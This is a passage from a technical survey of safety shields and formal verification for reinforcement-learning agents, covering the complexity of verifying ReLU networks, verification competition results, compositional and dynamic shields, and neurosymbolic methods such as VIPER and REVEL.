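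All this assumes that the shield can observe the state exactly. If its sensors leave the state uncertain, it has to keep a list of every state the agent might be in and allow only actions that are safe in all of them. A drone that may be in cell B1 or B2 of the windy grid must fly north, because hovering is unsafe in B2. A list can be unsafe even though each state on it is safe, for example if one state requires a left turn and another a right turn. The game therefore needs a position for every possible list. The drone's nine cells give 511 lists, and the number of lists for the car's 24,000 cells has more than 7,000 digits. Most of these lists never occur in practice, but in some games the number that do grows exponentially with the number of states.

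When outcomes are probabilistic, the agent cannot fully observe the state, and the run has no time limit, the problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can determine in every case whether some policy keeps the risk of disaster below a given threshold. A time limit makes the problem decidable because the agent then has only finitely many plans, although there may be far too many to check.

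Each additional agent adds variables to the model, and if the shield controls the other agents too, it must also check combinations of actions. Ten cars with four possible accelerations each have about a million joint actions. If each agent acts on its own observations and cannot share them, even the worst-case problem is undecidable in general.

If the algorithm works on a table of states, the computation of r_h for probabilistic shields grows only linearly with the horizon h, because the algorithm treats all runs that reach the same state alike. If a method follows each run separately, the number of runs grows exponentially. With four accelerations and three possible gusts, the car has 12 branches per step, which makes about 249,000 runs after five steps and 62 billion after ten. Limiting the total risk of a run also makes the table larger, because each entry must also record how much of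 the risk budget remains. A longer horizon may require more data too, as in the formal guarantee of Hashimoto and colleagues, which needs a separate, independently collected dataset for every step.

### Why neural networks are hard to verify

Verifying a neural network means proving that its output meets a condition for every input in some range. For example, a designer might want to prove that a policy brakes in every state close to a wall. Running the network on a million such states cannot prove this, because there are infinitely many others.

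Most work concerns networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. If the result is positive, the unit is active and outputs it unchanged. Otherwise, the unit is inactive and outputs 0. Once we know which units are active, the whole network is a linear function, which is easy to check. But n units have 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive. ACAS Xu, a set of small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, has 300 units per network and therefore about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations.

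Many of these combinations are impossible, but the number of possible ones can still grow exponentially. For example, the function 2·max(0, x) − 4·max(0, x − ½) uses two units to fold the interval from 0 to 1 in half, so its output rises from 0 to 1 and then falls back to 0. A second layer of the same kind folds the result again, giving four linear pieces. Thirty such layers have only 60 units but produce more than a billion pieces.

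Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. The problem is in NP because, if the network can violate the condition, an input that makes it do so is quick to check. It is NP-hard because a ReLU network can encode any problem from a class for which nobody knows a fast general method. A standard example is 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false values for the variables satisfies every clause in a list, where a typical clause is "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃".

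The encoding represents true as 1 and false as 0. For the clause above, one unit computes max(0, 1 − x₁ − (1 − x₂) − x₃), which is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. The network adds up these values for all clauses. It must also rule out inputs such as 0.5, which are neither true nor false. For each variable, two more units compute max(0, x) − max(0, 2x − 1), which for inputs between 0 and 1 is zero only at 0 and 1. The network adds up these values in a second sum. The clauses have a solution exactly if some input makes both sums zero. A method that could verify every ReLU network quickly could therefore also solve every 3-SAT problem quickly. Most computer scientists believe this is impossible, but nobody has proved it.

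### Bound propagation and branch-and-bound

Verifiers avoid checking every combination of active and inactive units by calculating bounds. For example, a network might have one input x between −1 and 1 and the output y = max(0, x) + max(0, −x), which is the absolute value of x. The designer wants to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. Interval arithmetic passes a range through each operation. Each unit's output is between 0 and 1, so the computed range for y is 0 to 2, and the proof fails. The true maximum is 1 because the two units are never active together, but interval arithmetic bounds each unit separately.

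Linear bounds preserve such connections. If z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, then max(0, z) is at most u(z − l)/(u − l). For the first unit this gives (x + 1)/2, and for the second (1 − x)/2. When the verifier adds them, x cancels and the upper bound on y is exactly 1, so the proof succeeds. In larger networks, the bounds usually remain somewhat loose.

If the bounds are too loose, the verifier can split the problem into cases, which is called branch-and-bound. In the example, it would consider x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 0 separately. In each case one unit is inactive, and even interval arithmetic shows that y is at most 1. Each split can double the number of cases, so 20 successive splits may produce about a million. The method works well when good bounds settle most cases after a few splits.

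The annual VNN-COMP competition tests how well neural network verification tools work in practice. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best tools again combined linear bounds with branch-and-bound on graphics processors. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 cases in the main track, either by proving the property or by finding a counterexample. A deliberately simple tool that used linear bounds without splitting solved 1,551. The main track had 24 sets of problems. In 2025 it had 16, and eight teams took part, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

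The table shows five of the 2026 sets, with the number of cases that the best tool for each set solved.

| Problem set | Parameters | Inputs | Time limit per case | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 186 of 186 |
| Encoded 3-SAT problems | 100 to 35,000 | 2 to 100 | about 100 s | 100 of 100 |
| Safety certificates for control systems | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | about 90 s | 12 of 12 |
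| CIFAR-100, image recognition | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 160 of 200 |
| TinyImageNet, image recognition | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 s | 178 of 200 |

The largest network in the competition had 138 million parameters, but size alone is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. Verifying an image network usually means checking whether tiny changes to one picture can alter the answer. Over such a small range of inputs, most units stay either active or inactive, which leaves few cases to check separately. A proof that a policy is safe has to cover a much larger part of the input space.

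Verification tools can fail to reach an answer even when they only have to check small changes to an image. In one problem set, which used image networks that researchers had trained to be verifiable, the best tool solved 38 of 60 cases. One of the organisers had chosen many of these cases for their difficulty. They came from a larger test in which α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds per case and ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000.

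Verifiers can also be wrong. Counting missing counterexamples as errors, the organisers found one incorrect result from α,β-CROWN and 94 from NeuralSAT, which came fourth. Vibecheck, which came second and was built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, had none. The true answer to most cases is unknown, so these figures would miss errors that no other tool exposed. Rounding can also cause errors, because many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic while the real network runs with finite precision. A result very close to the limit may therefore not hold for the software in use.

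### A network in a control loop

Most VNN-COMP problems concern a single evaluation of a network, but a policy acts repeatedly, and each action affects the next input. The verifier has to compute a set that contains every state the system could reach after the first step, then start the second step from that set, and so on. Any over-approximation in one step carries over into all later ones.

Suppose a drone starts within 1 metre of the middle of its lane. At each step, its policy observes the deviation x and moves the drone by u = −0.5x, so the deviation halves every time. Interval arithmetic treats x and u as independent, with x between −1 and 1 and u between −0.5 and 0.5 at the first step. Its bound therefore includes the case where the drone is at 1 and moves another 0.5 metres outwards, although the policy would move it inwards. The bound on the deviation grows to 1.5 metres after one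 step and 2.25 after two. After ten steps, it is almost 58 metres, while the true maximum is about 1 millimetre.

Zonotopes solve this problem because they record that x and u depend on the same factor. With x = α and u = −0.5α, the new deviation is 0.5α, which is exact. But a real policy is nonlinear, so its zonotope needs an extra term for the approximation error at each step. The larger set then straddles the switching point of more ReLUs, which makes the next approximation looser. If this feedback is strong enough, the computed set grows without limit even though the real system is stable.

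Verifiers divide the initial states into small boxes and analyse each one separately. For the quadrotor, CROWN-Reach divided only four of the 12 state variables, which produced 8 × 8 × 8 × 2 = 1,024 boxes. Dividing all 12 into eight parts each would have produced about 69 billion.

ARCH-COMP tests tools on problems of this kind. In 2026, four tools attempted 12 benchmarks, whose networks had at most 1,000 neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs. The table shows how long three of the tools took on some of the proofs. The fourth, immrax, modelled the network as updating its action continuously, so its results are not directly comparable.

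| Task | State variables | Time covered by the proof | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 5 s | 3 s | 3 s | 0.5 s |
| Double pendulum ("less robust" policy) | 4 | 1 s | not proved | 67 s | 825 s |
| Navigation, standard training | 4 | 6 s | 412 s | 135 s | not proved |
| Navigation, robust training | 4 | 6 s | 2 s | 22 s | 8 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 5 s | 33 s | 3,466 s | not proved |
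| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | not proved | not proved | not proved |

The number of state variables explains little of the difficulty. Two tools verified the quadrotor, which has 12 variables, while docking, with four variables and linear equations of motion, remained unsolved for another year. Sasaki and colleagues attribute docking's difficulty to its safety rule, a nonlinear speed limit that depends on the distance to the other spacecraft. In CORA's analysis, the simulated runs looked stable, but the computed set grew rapidly. On the navigation task, verification time depended heavily on how the policy was trained. CORA verified the robust policy, trained on sets of states, in 2 seconds, but took almost seven minutes to verify the standard policy, trained on single states.

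The successful proofs also cover only small sets of starting states. The quadrotor had to start within 0.4 metres of a fixed point, moving at no more than 0.4 m/s in each direction, perfectly level and not rotating. JuliaReach could prove the property only after shrinking each of the six uncertain ranges to a hundredth of its width. In another task, a policy had to balance a pole on a cart for ten seconds, making 50 decisions per second. CORA verified it after reducing each of four ranges to 40% of its width, which leaves less than 3% of the original set of starting states.

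From 2025 to 2026, the tools mainly got faster. The benchmarks and hardware were the same in both years, and Sasaki and colleagues found that the returning tools had essentially the same outcomes. JuliaReach's time for the double pendulum fell from 40 minutes to 14.

### Proven bounds and present limits

Some of these difficulties are permanent, while others reflect the methods available today. NP-completeness describes the hardest cases, and a tool can still solve a useful network quickly. The original verification of ACAS Xu took between seconds and days per case, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 cases with a limit of 116 seconds per case. The six-variable limit for Hamilton-Jacobi grids comes from their memory requirements, and other methods can handle larger systems with a smaller safe set or a weaker guarantee. The 1,000-neuron limit in ARCH-COMP reflects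 the organisers' choice of benchmarks, and nobody has shown that larger networks can't be verified.

Proving that a policy stays safe for unlimited time is even harder. A ReLU network that receives its own output as its next input can simulate any computer program, at least with exact arithmetic, so no algorithm can decide in every case whether such a loop ever reaches an unsafe state. If the number of decisions is fixed, the loop amounts to one larger network. The navigation policy has 128 neurons and makes 30 decisions, so the verifier must analyze 30 copies of the network, or 3,840 neurons, as well as the robot's motion between decisions.

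An invariant safe set avoids the long chain of steps, because the verifier only has to show that no single step leaves the set. Each safety certificate in VNN-COMP is a network that marks out a candidate for such a set. Yujie Yang and colleagues, who contributed these problems, combined the certificate, the policy and the equations of motion into a single network so that ordinary verifiers could check them together. Three tools settled all 12 cases and found counterexamples in six, which means the certificate was wrong in those cases. These systems had at most six state variables, and someone first had to find a candidate set worth checking.

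## Using the structure of the problem to cut the cost

A shield's table grows exponentially with the number of variables only if the shield has to track them all together. In many systems, some variables have no effect on safety, others hardly influence one another, and the agent visits only a small fraction of the possible states. Designers can use these facts to shrink the computation, but the safety guarantee then depends on the facts being true.

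### Leaving out what does not affect safety

The simplest method is to leave features out of the safety model. In the Pacman test by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, the shield's model omitted the coins. A board with 30 coins has 2³⁰, or about a billion, combinations of eaten and uneaten coins. Including them would require a separate copy of the model's 100,000 states for each combination. As long as the coins affect only the reward, the shield would permit the same actions in every copy.

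Omitting a feature is sound if the feature affects neither which states are unsafe nor how the remaining features change. The car's shield can ignore the fuel level only if the fuel's weight does not affect braking. Suppose a full tank cuts the maximum deceleration from 8 to 7.5 m/s². At 20 m/s, the car then needs 26.7 metres to stop instead of 25, and a shield that ignores the fuel and assumes 8 m/s² would let the car get too close to the wall. The designer can still leave the fuel out by always assuming 7.5 m/s², which makes the shield slightly stricter than necessary when the tank is empty.

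A designer can also consider other agents one at a time. Jansen and colleagues (2020), who introduced offline shields for probabilistic environments, did this for an agent that had to avoid four adversaries. According to *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022), the offline computation covered one adversary, and the shield combined the results for all four at runtime. On a map with 100 locations, the agent and four adversaries have 100⁵, or 10 billion, joint positions, while the agent and one adversary have 10,000. Even so, the computation took about six hours on a notebook computer for a horizon of ten steps.

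This shortcut can miss dangers that several adversaries create together. If one adversary enters a corridor from the left and another from the right, the agent could escape from either alone but not from both. Adding up the separate risks does not reveal the danger, because each is zero.

Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues write in their 2025 overview that shielding can handle environments with billions of states. Pranger and Könighofer write that their library works only for small state spaces, because it uses explicit-state models, which list every state separately. The two statements are probably compatible because a safety model can be much smaller than its environment. A tool that lists 10,000 states for a pair of agents can help to shield an environment with 10 billion, since only the number of states the algorithm has to search limits the computation. If all the differences between an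 environment's billions of states matter for safety, the safety model can't leave any of them out, and the overview's figure doesn't show that shielding is feasible.

### Analysing only the near future

A shield can also wait until runtime and analyse only the states that the agent might soon reach. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2020), in *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems*, proposed this method for agents that do not have to make a decision at every step. A service robot, for example, has nothing to decide while it drives along a corridor, so the shield can use that time to prepare for the next crossing:

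1. When the robot enters the corridor, the shield builds a model of every position that the other agents could occupy by the time the robot reaches the crossing. The model also covers the h steps after that.
2. For each corridor that the robot could take next, the shield computes the lowest achievable probability of a collision, assuming that the robot acts as safely as possible from then on.
3. When the robot arrives, the shield blocks the corridors that are too risky.

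The model needs probabilities for the other agents' choices. Suppose another robot will turn left or right with equal probability, and that turning left would make a collision in corridor A unavoidable. The shield then gives corridor A a risk of 0.5. If the other robot turns right while there is still time, the shield can repeat the calculation and lower the risk to zero.

Könighofer and colleagues tested the method on a two-player version of Snake, in which each snake collects its own apples and must not run into itself or the other snake. They timed 200 shield computations. With a horizon of up to 17 steps, even the slowest took less than a second. With 20 steps, the average was below one second, but the slowest took about three. Near 30 steps, the average was more than ten seconds and the slowest ones took minutes.

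The length of the snakes had little effect on computing time. Longer snakes can lie on the map in far more ways, but the shield never has to list most of those positions. Computing time did grow exponentially with the horizon, because a longer horizon multiplies the routes the shield has to consider.

The comparison with the six hours that Jansen and colleagues needed is rough, because the environments and the numbers of adversaries differed. Könighofer and colleagues also estimate that an offline shield with a horizon near 30 would take days to compute, since each of thousands of decision states would need more than ten seconds. But 10,000 states at ten seconds each would take about 28 hours, which a designer might accept for a computation that runs only once.

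With a horizon of 15, the shield prevented every loss by collision while a simple Q-learning agent was training. The trained agent won 96 of 100 games with its shield, compared with 54 for an agent that trained and played without one. In a riskier version of the game, a deep Q-learning agent that trained and played without a shield won 870 of 1,000 games. Agents that had trained with a shield won only 698 to 776 games when they played without it, even those that had received a penalty for every blocked action. When they played with a shield, all the agents won between 906 and 925 games, including the one that had trained without one.

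The method's computing time has no upper limit, so the agent must be able to wait if the shield has not finished. It does not suit a car that has to decide every half second, because the shield would have little time to compute and would have to consider a new choice at every step. The shield also ignores everything beyond its horizon, so an agent may enter an area where every option is risky and the shield can only permit the least risky one. To make this less likely, Könighofer and colleagues recommend a horizon longer than the distance between neighbouring crossings.

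### Dividing the problem among several shields

If the parts of a system affect each other in only a few ways, each part can have its own shield. Suppose ten cars drive in a line. A single table for the whole line would cover ten speeds and nine gaps. With 120 cells for each speed and 200 for each gap, it would have about 3 × 10⁴¹ cells. A separate shield for one of the following cars needs only that car's speed, the speed of the car in front and the gap between them, so its table has about 2.9 million cells. If the cars are identical, they can all use the same table.

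Each shield then has to assume something about the car in front, for example that it never brakes harder than 6 m/s², and that car's shield must guarantee it. Such assume-guarantee reasoning is sound if the guarantees do not depend on each other in a circle. In the line of cars, each shield relies only on the car in front, so there is no circle. At a junction, however, two shields might each assume that the other car will give way, and both cars would drive on.

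A guarantee also limits what the agent keeping it can do. For example, a car that may not brake harder than 6 m/s² needs 33 metres to stop from 20 m/s, instead of 25. Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025) note in *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* that Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling use assume-guarantee reasoning to build independent shields for agents that share a safety rule.

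Carr and colleagues divide the environment of a single agent that cannot fully observe its state. Their shields have to work with sets of states the agent might be in. One of their test environments, an 8-by-8 grid with traps, has 65 states and therefore about 4 × 10¹⁹ possible sets. They split the grid into quadrants and add to each quadrant the neighbouring states that the agent could enter from it. Each resulting model has 37 states and about 1.4 × 10¹¹ possible sets.

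Each quadrant gets its own shield, and the agent may take only actions that all the local shields permit. If the agent might be in either of two quadrants, its action must be safe in both. The quadrants must cover every state, and their models must include every transition that can happen.

Each local model treats the states just across its boundary as end points where nothing more happens, so its shield cannot detect that one of them leads into a trap. Carr and colleagues therefore add the possible entry points to the starting states of the next quadrant, whose shield must be able to take over from there. Their theorem about avoiding unsafe states proves that no permitted action leads to one, but not that the agent always has a permitted action.

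The table shows some of the results. In Refuel, a rover must cross a grid without running out of energy. In Evade, the agent flees from a faster robot, and in Intercept it tries to catch one. The time limit was 100,000 seconds, or almost 28 hours.

| Task | States in the full model | Time for a single shield | Time for local shields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with traps, 10 by 10 | 101 | 598 s | 55 s |
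| Grid with traps, 20 by 20 | 401 | timed out | 1,605 s |
| Refuel, medium | 1,201 | 816 s | 150 s |
| Refuel, large | 4,609 | timed out | 860 s |
| Evade, medium | 10,368 | 1,510 s | 213 s |
| Intercept, medium | 9,690 | 1,861 s | 450 s |
| Intercept, large | 49,235 | timed out | 4,601 s |

For each task where Carr and colleagues report the number of states, the largest environment solved with local shields was between 1.6 and 5.1 times as large as the largest solved with a single shield. These sizes do not support their claim that the method works in environments two orders of magnitude larger than earlier methods could handle. Where both methods finished, local shields were up to 11 times as fast, although on the smallest grid they took two seconds and the single shield took one.

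The researchers chose the divisions by hand to match the symmetry of the tasks, using 16 regions for Evade and Intercept. They suggest that an algorithm could instead look for groups of states with few transitions between one group and another. In an environment without such groups, the method would probably save little.

### Adapting a shield when the rules change

A new safety rule normally requires a new shield. This is a problem for a robot that discovers obstacles as it moves, because every obstacle adds a rule. Computing a shield for every combination of rules in advance is infeasible, since n rules have 2ⁿ combinations. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (Corsi, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) instead computes one shield for each rule in advance and combines the relevant ones at runtime.

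The combined shield starts with the actions that every individual shield permits, which can leave some states with no permitted action. For example, if one rule forbids a robot from going left at a fork and another forbids it from going right, each shield permits one path, but neither path is permitted by both. The algorithm must then mark the fork as dangerous and search backwards from it, as it would for an ordinary shield. The search is faster because the individual shields have already removed many transitions. Corsi and colleagues prove that it produces exactly the same shield as computing one from scratch, provided that each individual shield permits every action that is safe under its own rule.

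The method was tested on a simulated vehicle described by two position coordinates and a direction. The vehicle could see obstacles only within a square area around it. Even the coarsest grid divided this area into 400 squares, any of which might contain an obstacle, so there were 2⁴⁰⁰ possible arrangements but only 400 individual rules. Preparing the shields took between 3 and 19 minutes, depending on the grid. At runtime, combining them was up to five times faster than computing a new shield at each step.

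The computation still averaged between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per step, and the vehicle was supposed to decide every 0.1 seconds. On the finer grids, the computation may therefore be too slow for real driving if the vehicle has to wait for each result.

The shield treats everything outside the visible area as an obstacle, so the vehicle always has a way to stay inside the area it has already seen. If the shield for a new view cannot keep the vehicle safe from its current position, the old shield stays in force until a later one can replace it. In principle, the old shield could also stay in force while a slow computation finishes. The safety argument works only if the obstacles do not move. The vehicle never hit an obstacle in the simulations, but it sometimes got stuck.

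Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Follow the STARs*, store the shield as strategy templates, which make it easier to add rules later. The templates also cover goals that ordinary safety shields cannot enforce, such as returning to a charging station again and again. A template forbids some actions and requires the agent to eventually stop using certain others. It can also list a group of actions and require the agent to keep taking at least one of them if it keeps returning to the states where they are available.

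To enforce a goal, the shield changes the policy's probabilities. It counts how often the agent has passed up a listed action, adds γ times that count to the action's probability, and rescales all the probabilities so that they sum to 1. Suppose a drone at a junction heads for its charger with probability 0.05, and γ = 0.1. After the drone has passed up the charger five times, the probability rises to (0.05 + 0.5)/1.5, or about 37%. After 20 times, it is 68%. The shield also removes any action whose probability falls to a set threshold, so the drone must eventually take the route to the charger. The count then resets to zero. A small γ changes the policy only slightly, and the operator can raise it when the battery runs low.

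When a new rule arrives, the algorithm computes a template for it and merges that template with the existing one. If an actuator breaks permanently, the shield forbids the actions that need it. As at the fork, the merged templates can forbid every action, and the algorithm must then resolve the conflict. The guarantee continues only if the agent can still satisfy all the rules together from its current state. Anand and colleagues point out that many robots meet this condition when the new rules only add goals, because they can usually drive back to any relevant place.

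Computing templates for the first time has the same worst-case complexity as computing an ordinary strategy for the same rules, so the method saves time only when the rules change.

### Fitting the grid to the safe set

The car shows why the coordinate changes of Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues allow larger cells. Let m = d − v²/16 be the car's spare distance, so that the safe set is simply m ≥ 0. Holding an acceleration a for half a second changes m to

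m − (8 + a)(4v + a)/64.

At 30 metres and 20 m/s, m is 5. If the cells are 0.5 metres by 0.25 m/s, the car's cell contains values of m from 5 to 5.5 and speeds from 20 to 20.25 m/s. Braking at 4 m/s² lowers m by at most 4.81 metres anywhere in this cell, so at least 0.19 metres remain and the shield can permit this action. With a grid over d and v and cells of the same size, the shield had to block it.

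The new coordinates also stop rounding errors from accumulating. Full braking leaves m unchanged because the formula contains the factor 8 + a. A slow car that brakes therefore stays in the same range of m, and stationary cars no longer need their own cells.

To keep the guarantee, the designer must be able to assign every real state to a cell in the new coordinates and must include every transition between those cells. The main difficulty is finding good coordinates. A designer who knows that the car needs v²/16 metres to stop already has its safe set and does not need a grid. Changing the coordinates is more useful when such a formula describes only part of the problem, for example when the car must also obey a traffic-light rule. The number of cells still grows exponentially with the number of variables, so the gain comes from using fewer cells for each variable. The method combines well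 with others, and Corsi and colleagues suggest using it to prepare the grids for their dynamic shields.

### Running the shield only where the policy needs it

Shields often check actions that were safe anyway. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* using Particle World, a simulated task in which an agent steers around obstacles to a target. They trained more than 250 agents and selected the five best, which reached the target in 91 to 97% of runs. None of the five collided in 100 random trials, but a verifier found inputs for which each would act unsafely. A shield prevented all collisions and changed only 5 to 11% of the actions, but episodes took 31 to 40 times as much computing time with it.

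Their solution is to verify the trained network in as much of the input space as possible and run the shield only in the rest. A program first divides the input space into boxes and uses random samples to estimate where the policy is safe. It keeps splitting each box until it finds no unsafe samples there, or gives up and classifies the box as unsafe. The verifier Marabou then checks the boxes that seem safe. If it finds a counterexample in a box, that box is also classified as unsafe.

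In Particle World, this left about 60,000 unsafe boxes on average, and searching them at every step would have offset much of the reduction in computation. The method therefore merges them into fewer, larger boxes. These may include inputs for which the policy is safe, so the shield sometimes runs unnecessarily, but it still runs whenever it is needed. A solver can then compress the merged boxes into a short logical formula.

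Outside these boxes, the shield can stay off because the verifier has proved that every action the policy takes there satisfies the safety rule. Each proof covers only one evaluation of the network, so the rule itself must account for safety at later steps. For the car, the verifier would have to prove that the next state satisfies v² ≤ 16d.

In Particle World, the shield now ran in 29 to 45% of the steps, and the computing time fell to between 13 and 22 times that of the unshielded policy. Verification took 1.4 to 2.3 hours per policy on a cluster with 160 processors, and the rest of the preparation took less than 15 minutes. The absolute slowdown depends on the shield, which had to check 1,000 logical formulas in these tests. With a simpler shield, there would be less computing time to save.

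The second task, in which a robot navigates an unknown area without a map, gave less consistent results. The full shield multiplied computing time by 4.4 to 4.8. Running the shield only when needed reduced that factor to between 1.5 and 1.8 for three of the five policies, which needed it in fewer than 4% of steps. For the other two, which needed it in more than half of steps, the factor was still about 3.5. Looking up the boxes probably accounts for much of the remaining extra time, because one policy took 1.6 times as long as it did without a shield even though the shield ran in only 1.3% of its steps.

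In this second task, Corsi and colleagues skipped the formal verification to save time and relied on the random samples alone, so the policy's actions outside the boxes have only a probabilistic guarantee. In both tasks, they left out the compressed formula because evaluating it took slightly longer than searching the boxes.

Because further training invalidates the proofs, the method currently suits finished policies better than policies that are still learning.

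## Neural policies guarded by symbolic policies

Neurosymbolic methods avoid reverifying a neural network after every update. They give the agent a second policy in symbolic form, such as a decision tree or a few linear formulas, and verify only that one. The network controls the agent as long as the agent stays in states from which the symbolic policy is provably safe. This is supposed to make verification practical, because the symbolic policy is small and the network never has to be analysed. Whether it does depends on how small a useful symbolic policy can be and how much computation it takes to find one.

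### Decision trees extracted from networks

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) presented an early method, VIPER, which trains a decision tree to imitate a neural policy and then uses the tree in its place. The tree compares one state variable at a time with a threshold, such as whether the wall is less than 25 metres away, until it reaches a leaf, which gives the action. All states that end at the same leaf form a box and get the same action, so a verifier can handle them together.

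VIPER builds on DAGGER, an older imitation algorithm. DAGGER lets the current tree control the agent, records what the network would have done in each state the tree reached, and trains a new tree on all the records so far. DAGGER counts every disagreement with the network equally, whereas VIPER gives more weight to states where a mistake could lose more return, measured as the difference in expected return between the network's action and the worst one. For the car, the choice of acceleration matters little on an empty road but a great deal near the wall, so VIPER would give more weight to states near the wall. In the Atari game Pong, VIPER achieved a perfect score with a tree of 769 nodes, while DAGGER needed 7,967.

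Smaller trees are faster to analyse. For five random states in Pong, Bastani and colleagues computed how much the state could change before the policy chose a different action. This took less than 3 seconds per state for VIPER's tree and 36 to 40 seconds for DAGGER's. With a neural policy, the verifier Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds for four of the states and had not finished the fifth after an hour. The test covers only single decisions, so it doesn't show that a policy is safe over time.

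The VIPER researchers proved safety over time for a simplified version of Pong with five state variables. VIPER extracted a decision tree with 31 nodes that played perfectly in tests, but a solver found a case where the ball started near the edge of the screen and the paddle swung back and forth and missed it. The researchers added one node by hand to fix this, a kind of repair that isn't possible with a neural network. The solver then proved that the repaired tree never loses. Each check took less than five seconds.

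Their other safety proof covered much less. It showed in 1.5 seconds that a three-node tree keeps a pole upright on a moving cart, but only for the first ten decisions and with a linear approximation of the dynamics. Their largest tree, for a simulated running robot, had 9,757 nodes and earned almost as much reward as the network (4,014 compared with 4,189), but they reported no safety proof for it.

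König, Marton and colleagues (2026) showed in *VESPA* that a policy proved safe for ten steps can still fail later. They trained their own cart-pole trees with VIPER and selected three with nearly perfect returns. Their verifier proved all three safe for ten steps but none for 200, and two failed in actual runs. One of these two failed from only 12 of 100 million random starting states, so a test of 1,000 runs would almost certainly have missed the problem.

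Two other papers criticise the size of VIPER's trees. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) argues that the trees do not offer the best trade-off between size and performance. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) says that people cannot work through the deeper trees by hand to explain an action.

### Programs that imitate a network

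A tree that replaces the network has to perform the task as well as the network. Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019), in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, removed this requirement by leaving the network in control and using the symbolic policy only as a shield. They expected a much simpler policy to be enough for safety, citing a robot that could stand up under a linear policy but could not learn to walk efficiently with one.

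The main example is a pendulum that has to stay upright. Its state is its angle η and angular velocity ω. The designer specifies the form of the program, here θ₁η + θ₂ω, and an algorithm searches for the two coefficients. It tries small random changes to them and moves in the direction that brings the program's actions closer to the network's, with a large penalty for runs that reach an unsafe state. The resulting program was −12.05η − 5.87ω.

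To prove the program safe, a solver looks for a polynomial E that meets three conditions:

- E is positive in every unsafe state.
- E is zero or negative in every starting state.
- E never increases from one step to the next while the program controls the pendulum.

The states where E ≤ 0 then form an invariant safe set. If the solver finds no such polynomial, the algorithm halves the size of the starting region and tries again with a new program. It covers the remaining starting states with further programs, each with its own proof, and joins the programs with if-then rules.

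A polynomial of degree four in two variables has 15 coefficients, which a solver can handle easily. With 12 variables, it has 1,820. The number of coefficients grows much more slowly than the number of cells in a grid, but it still limits which systems such a proof is practical for.

Zhu and colleagues tested whether a new shield could adapt an existing network to a stricter rule. They had trained the network with the pendulum's angle limited to 90° and its angular velocity to 90° per second, then lowered the limits to 30° and 30° per second without retraining it. In 1,000 runs of 5,000 steps each, the unshielded pendulum entered the unsafe region 41 times. The new shield prevented all 41 violations and overrode only 414 of the five million decisions. Across all their test systems, shielding typically added no more than a few per cent to the computing time.

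The proof applies to a simplified pendulum, because Zhu and colleagues replaced trigonometric terms with polynomial approximations and continuous motion with discrete steps. They also synthesised the shield after training, so it could not protect the agent during learning.

### REVEL: updating the shield during training

Anderson, Verma and colleagues (2020), in *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration*, presented REVEL, which protects the agent during training and improves the shield as the network learns. The agent's policy h combines a neural policy f, a symbolic policy g and an invariant safe set φ in which g is provably safe. It also uses a worst-case model P#, where P#(s, a) is the set of all states that could follow if the agent takes action a in state s. The policy is

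h(s) = f(s) if P#(s, f(s)) ⊆ φ, and h(s) = g(s) otherwise.

For the car, φ could be the set v² ≤ 16d, and g could be full braking. At 30 metres and 20 m/s, the car would then brake fully if the network proposed +4, but would follow the network if it proposed −4.

Like a weak backup policy, a cautious g keeps the network inside a small safe set, however good the network becomes. REVEL therefore replaces g and φ several times during training. It starts from a shield and a proof that the designer supplies, then repeats three steps:

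1. **Lift.** REVEL trains a network f to imitate g, and combines f, g and φ into the policy h.
2. **Update.** It improves f with ordinary reinforcement learning while g and φ stay fixed.
3. **Project.** It searches for a new symbolic policy that imitates h as closely as possible and is provably safe, and computes a new set φ for it.

This procedure is a form of mirror descent, an optimisation method that takes a step in one space and then projects the result onto a more restricted one. Here, it takes the step in the space of combined policies and projects the result onto the space of verifiable shields. The verifier runs only during projection, so the network can change at every training step without a new proof.

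### Finding a new shield that is provably safe

REVEL's shields are piecewise linear. Linear inequalities divide the states into regions, and within each region the action is a linear function of the state. The projection step starts with the current shield, cuts one of its regions in two with a plane, and fits a new linear function on each side. If the resulting shield imitates h better than the best one so far, REVEL keeps it. REVEL repeats this process a fixed number of times.

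Ordinary imitation might produce an unsafe function, so before each imitation step, REVEL computes a range for every coefficient such that all policies within these ranges are safe. It then adjusts the coefficients to imitate h more closely and moves any that leave their ranges back inside. The next step starts with new ranges around the new policy, so REVEL never has to compute the full set of safe policies.

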